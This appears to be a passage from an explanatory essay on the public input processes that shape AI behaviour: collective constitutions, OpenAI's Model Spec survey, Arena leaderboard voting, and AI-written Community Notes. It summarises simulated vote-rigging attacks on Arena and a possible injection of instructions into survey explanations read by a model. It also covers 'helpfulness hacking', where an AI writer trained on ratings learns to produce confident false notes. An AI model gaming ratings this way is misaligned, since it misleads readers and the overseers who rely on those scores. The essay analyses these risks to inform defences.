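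None of this stops someone from buying an account, or from paying a voter who lets them watch. Secrecy can also lead people to bribe voters for something they can still check. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser, in *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), studied newspaper reports from New York before and after the state introduced the secret ballot around 1890. Once parties could no longer check how a person had voted, they increasingly paid their opponents' supporters to stay at home, because they could still see who turned up.

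## What do the processes that shape AI values publish, and have they been gamed?

AI developers collect public input in two main ways. Some recruit people and ask them how a model should behave. Others train on votes or ratings that people give for another purpose, such as comparing chatbots or correcting posts on X. Either way, some procedure turns many people's judgements into a model's behaviour, and the people running it have to decide how much of the procedure to publish.

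### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, trains its models to follow a list of written principles it calls a constitution. During training, a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the main model learns to give more answers like it. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution that Claude had in 2023. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried writing another one with the public.

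*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions. Polis users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. A survey company recruited the participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had submitted confused statements in a trial run. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

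Polis groups people who vote alike, and in this case it produced two groups. The organisers then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

This is a simple form of bridging, because a statement needs support in both groups. The effective cut-off was 0.723. Suppose that group A has 800 people and group B has 200:

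| Invented statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit uncertainty | 90% | 85% | 89% | 0.765 | Yes |
| Keep answers short | 98% | 70% | 92% | 0.686 | No |
| Be polite | 99% | 74% | 94% | 0.733 | Yes |
| Cite sources | 86% | 84% | 86% | 0.722 | No |

"Keep answers short" has more support overall than "Admit uncertainty", but it fails because nearly a third of the smaller group doesn't agree with it.

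The last two rows show why the exact formula matters. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, says the organisers kept statements that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups. A reader would therefore expect "Cite sources", with at least 84% support in each group, to score higher than "Be polite", with only 74% in one of them, but under the formula it scores lower. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement that 88% of every group supports scores 0.774 with two groups and 0.681 with three, so sorting the same people differently could have changed which statements passed.

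Nobody could have aimed at the cut-off while voting, because it did not exist yet. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then accepted the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. They thought training was more likely to work if the two documents were about equally long and dense.

### What staff did by hand

Between the votes and the finished model, people made many decisions that no formula covered:

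- The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. One casualty was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to do that.
- Two people split the statements into separate ideas, and three people merged those that overlapped. Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one long principle.
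- Staff reworded every statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
- Early versions of the model answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the training data about harmlessness.

Merging duplicate ideas affects how much each one counts. Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, while the organisers tried to include each public idea only once. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and says it isn't sure it made the right choice.

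The organisers published the anonymised votes, the statements before and after cleaning, the scoring code, and the constitution. Anthropic also published a list of its subjective decisions. An outsider can therefore recalculate every score and object to a particular merger or deletion of statements. In this respect the experiment was about as open as Community Notes.

The step from constitution to model is much harder to check. Anthropic doubted that its own team could have done the training without close help from the people who invented the method. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. They compared the model trained on the public's constitution with one trained in the same way on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine measures and did equally well in language and mathematics, although only about half the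 ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. If the training had failed to instil a few of the public's principles, these tests would probably not have revealed it.

Neither account reports any attempt to game the process. The resulting model was an experiment, so there was little to gain, and a stranger could not simply sign up. But the formula is easier to manipulate through the smaller group. If 20 more people joined that group in the example and all disagreed with "Admit uncertainty", support for it there would fall from 85% to 77% and its score would fall to 0.70, below the cut-off. The same 20 people in the larger group would lower the score only to 0.75.

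### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In August 2025 it compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that participants gave their views without reading the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

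To find out where the public and the Spec differed, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same answers. The participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of using the disagreements to edit the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested each draft on the Ranker. For example, if most participants preferred a refusal that gave a reason, but the Ranker put a blunt refusal first, the model might add a sentence about giving reasons and keep it if the Ranker's rankings then matched the preferences of more participants.

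In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. This was slower, but the researcher sometimes noticed things the automated version missed. For example, the researcher could infer from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

Internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging a single answer. For example, someone might be happy for a model to write a persuasive political message without considering the effect of a campaign generating a million of them.

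That is a sensible reason for a review, but the review meant that OpenAI had no complete aggregation rule to publish. It published people's judgements, then decided in private which edits to make. No level of public support would have guaranteed an edit, and OpenAI says it was less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec.

OpenAI released the participants' responses as a public dataset and described its methods and the proposals it considered. Outsiders can work out which answers people preferred, but they can't recalculate the final decisions. OpenAI warns that the list of disagreements may change if a different model does the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the proposed edits reflected what they had meant.

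OpenAI reports no gaming. A participant might try it by putting instructions in the written explanations, addressed to the model that reads them, but reviewers would still have to accept any strange proposal that resulted. OpenAI had far more influence than any participant could have gained this way, because it chose the prompts, prepared the answers, built the Ranker and made the final decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in.

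### Arena's votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It is meant to rank models, but it also influences how they behave, because developers use its results to choose between versions of a model and use its conversations to improve their models.

The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a score such that:

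chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should therefore beat it 64% of the time. The program finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so every score depends on the others. If B is just ahead of A and then loses to a much weaker model, B's score falls and A may overtake it, even though A was not in that comparison.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, says that the ranking code is open source and that anyone can audit the leaderboard using public data. Arena also keeps a public log of changes to its method. But it releases only a fraction of the votes and conversations, so outsiders can test the method but cannot fully recalculate the current ranking.

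### How many votes it takes to move a model

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker first has to recognise the model to vote for. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and several universities, found that this was easy. A simple program that looked at which words an answer contained could pick out a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then used past votes to simulate an attack:

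| Change in rank | Votes for the chosen model | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit so many prompts because the chosen model seldom comes up. Without defences, the main expense would be about $440 to build the recognition program. Arena already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect bots, and it was adding logins and puzzles to block automated voting. The researchers also suggested rejecting or discounting reused prompts, which would force the attacker to pay about $2.20 for each new prompt. If all 206,000 prompts had to be new, moving from fifth place to first would cost roughly $450,000.

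They also suggest hiding the true result. Attackers can avoid suspicion by voting like ordinary users whenever the model they are targeting is absent, and the public ranking shows them which models ordinary users prefer. If Arena published slightly inaccurate scores, attackers who copied them would vote a little differently from everyone else, which would give them away. But Arena would also be knowingly showing honest visitors a wrong ranking. In simulations, adding more noise to the scores caught more attackers but moved models further from their correct positions.

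*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Every vote can affect every model's score, so the simulated attacker identified both models in each comparison and voted whichever way helped the chosen model. A few hundred of these votes could raise its rank.

Their results also give a rare estimate of how much published data helps an attacker. In a realistic simulation with 25 models, an attacker with the full voting history raised a model by about five places on average, while one who knew only the published scores raised it by about three. Withholding the votes weakened the attack but didn't stop it, and Arena could hardly withhold the scores too, since a leaderboard exists to publish them.

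Min and colleagues tested several defences. A check for unusual voting patterns worked well until the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, which cut the detection rate to 20% and the attacker's gain by less than 15%. When they discarded votes that contradicted strong past results, the attacker still gained at least six places in their larger simulation.

When the leading models are close, very few votes may decide which comes first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers from MIT and IBM could change the top model by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. The researchers searched for the two votes that mattered most, and an attacker can't delete other people's votes. Still, a company that advertises first place may owe it to a couple of unusual votes.

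### Rigging the ranking with honest votes

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks that don't require anyone to lie. It points out that the Bradley-Terry model in effect carries out a Borda count, a voting method in which candidates earn points for every rival that a voter ranks below them. Adding a candidate with no chance of winning can then change who wins.

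Suppose every pair of models meets equally often, so the ranking follows average win rates. Model B beats model A in 60% of their contests. A beats a weak model, C, 85% of the time, while B beats C only 70%. B is ahead, with an average of 65% to A's 62.5%. If someone adds an identical copy of C, A's average rises to 70% and B's only to 66.7%, so A takes the lead although no voter has changed their mind.

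In a dataset of about 100,000 real votes, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model moved one model from 19th place to 4th. The researchers also raised the model Reka Core from 33rd to 18th by adding contests in Hungarian, a language in which it did relatively well. Every vote in those contests could be sincere. Combining extra models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places.

These attacks used up to 10,000 extra votes, about a tenth of the dataset. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total, so a similar effect on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, might take about 500,000. Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as the one for coding, are closer in size to the dataset and so more exposed.

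Publishing the formula helped the researchers find these weaknesses and a possible repair. Kiribati has used a Borda count in elections, and candidates' supporters there have exploited it. The same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, which gives 1 point to a voter's first choice, 1/2 to the second and 1/3 to the third. When the leaderboard's formula was adapted to use Nauru's idea, the largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose very slightly, so the change prevents extreme cases more than small ones.

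All of these attacks were simulated. In early 2025 Arena knew of no real attempt to rig its votes, and for ethical reasons Fleisig and colleagues did not try their methods on the live site. Someone may have rigged the votes unnoticed, particularly by voting sincerely on carefully chosen prompts.

### Advantages that needed no fake votes

The best-documented distortions at Arena came from how it worked with developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

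Testing many versions can raise the best score by luck alone. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers had very unequal access to what users typed. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena had also silently withdrawn 205 models, although its code officially listed only 47 as retired.

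Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena about how seldom its model appeared. Arena disputed much of the study. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had room for. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions added only about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that the advantage faded as new votes came in. It also objected that the related test used an AI judge instead of human voters.

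Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the advantage of having tried 27 versions to find out what voters like. According to The Decoder, Arena's team argued that if private testing helps models to "optimize for millions of people's preferences", that is a good thing. That would be true if voters' first impressions matched what people want from a model in the long run, and if the public got the version that the voters had seen.

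The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 that it had optimised for the leaderboard. The ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it. This is gaming, because Meta raised its position without improving the model that people could use.

The rating formula was public throughout, but checking it would have revealed none of these problems. They came from which models took part, how often each one appeared and which scores Arena published. Similarly, in the library vote, a town could count every vote correctly and still get a skewed answer if it invited one district to vote three times as often as the others.

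Arena has since tightened its rules. It keeps a public list of retired models, and marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants an early score before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. But Arena has not met the researchers' main demand, to publish every result permanently. It still sends the results for unreleased models privately to the developer, which can also withdraw a model before the test finishes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many versions scored worse than the one released.

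### AI writers that learn from ratings

Community Notes can also become a way to train AI. A handful of AI writers now produce most of the notes that reach readers, while people still rate the notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025) described this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* and proposed using the ratings to improve the AI writers. Three of the paper's nine authors work on Community Notes at X.

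The training, which Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback, would work in three steps. A developer uses past ratings to build a model that predicts how different kinds of contributor would rate a draft. A program combines the predictions into an expected note score, much as Community Notes combines real ratings. The AI writer then produces many drafts, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that scores well.

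X's public notes and ratings supply the training data. Honest developers can use them to learn what people with different views find helpful, but so can attackers who want to plan a fake consensus. The proposal would let any developer submit notes without requiring them to publish how they trained their writers.

The main danger is what Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". Suppose an AI writer drafts two notes about a disputed photograph. One accurately says that nobody has established where it was taken, and has a predicted score of 0.38. The other confidently names a city, cites two articles that don't quite support the claim, and has a predicted score of 0.46. Training on these scores rewards the false note. This can happen even if nobody intends it and all the raters are real and honest.

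Li and colleagues present this as a risk but don't report a case of it. But ratings already influence what AI writers work on. X restricts writers whose notes succeed too rarely, and the developer of one bot for correcting election rumours has also had it write about health. The bot's notes on harmless subjects such as body odour do well, while those on vaccines get a hostile reception.

Hiding the note scores would not prevent any of this, because a writer could still learn by seeing which notes appear, just as spammers learn by seeing which messages arrive. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI tools that present arguments for and against a note, and rewarding writers for trying new approaches so they don't all settle on the same bland style.

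They also worry that AI writers could produce more notes than people can rate. One remedy is a program that groups similar notes and sends raters only a small, varied selection. That program would become part of the aggregation rule, because a note it leaves out would have little chance of appearing. If X kept the program secret, outsiders could recalculate every score but still not know why nobody had rated a particular note.

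### How these processes differ from spam filters and Community Notes

Five features affect whether publishing a rule does more good than harm. The entries below are rough. "Recruited panel" means a process like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

| | Spam filter | Community Notes | Arena | Recruited panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone with email | Anyone who qualifies as a contributor | Any visitor | People the organisers select |
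| Decisions | One for every message | Millions of notes | A ranking under constant revision | One document per round |
| Payoff from an attack | Spam gets delivered | A note appears or vanishes | Publicity and customers | A rule that affects every user |
| Time for errors to show | Minutes or hours | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Months, or never |
| Reversal | Retrain the filter | Remove the note | Recount the votes | Edit the text and retrain the model |

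The case for publishing the formula is stronger when organisers recruit the participants. Someone who understands group-aware consensus can't exploit it without an invitation, whereas anyone who understands Arena's formula can start voting. Panels are small, so bribing twenty members could change the result. That is the best argument for secrecy here, but it supports hiding who the members are, and withholding answers that a briber could trace to them, more than it supports hiding the formula.

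Having so few decisions strengthens the case for secrecy, at least until the decision is final. Someone who wants to influence a constitution gets one attempt and no practice, whereas a spammer can send thousands of test messages. Secrecy also hinders an attacker most when there is only one decision to rig, as the comparison with population sampling showed. But organisers who use a rule only once can publish it afterwards with little harm. They could also settle the cut-off after the votes are in, as Anthropic's team did, although they would then have to show that they hadn't picked it to get the result they wanted.

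The payoff is harder to judge. Inserting a principle into the constitution of a popular model could affect all of its users, which might justify spending far more than the $30.50 it takes to rig a note. Arena's ranking already has direct cash value because, according to DeFi Rate, betting markets on the "best AI model" use Arena's text leaderboard to decide who gets paid. Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* lists $1.97 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. Sums this large are the strongest case for secrecy, because they attract attackers who can use any published details.

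But a large prize also makes it worthwhile to bribe an employee for the secret, and the companies involved have the most to gain. At Arena, the documented gaming was by a developer and the alleged favouritism was by the organisers, while the vote-rigging attacks have only been simulated. On that evidence, the size of the prize is a reason to publish the algorithm, including how the operator treats its largest customers.

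Errors that take a long time to notice are a clearer reason to publish. People can see spam in their inbox without knowing how the filter works, but they are unlikely to notice that a model is a little less frank because staff merged two principles, so someone has to be able to inspect the process. A defender of secrecy could reply that a successful attack would also go unnoticed for a long time, so the operator should make attacks as hard as possible to plan.

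Another reason to publish is that some mistakes are hard to reverse, though this only applies if publication comes early enough. A developer can edit a constitution in minutes, but retraining a model takes much longer, so it is better for critics to find a flaw before training starts. The strongest argument against publication is that it can't be reversed either. A developer that is unsure can show the details to a few auditors and publish them later, but it can't make attackers forget them once they are published.

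Training on open ratings makes reversal even harder. If X discovers that a well-written note was false, it can take the note down within minutes, but an AI writer that has learned from the note's high score will keep writing similar notes until its developer finds out and retrains it.
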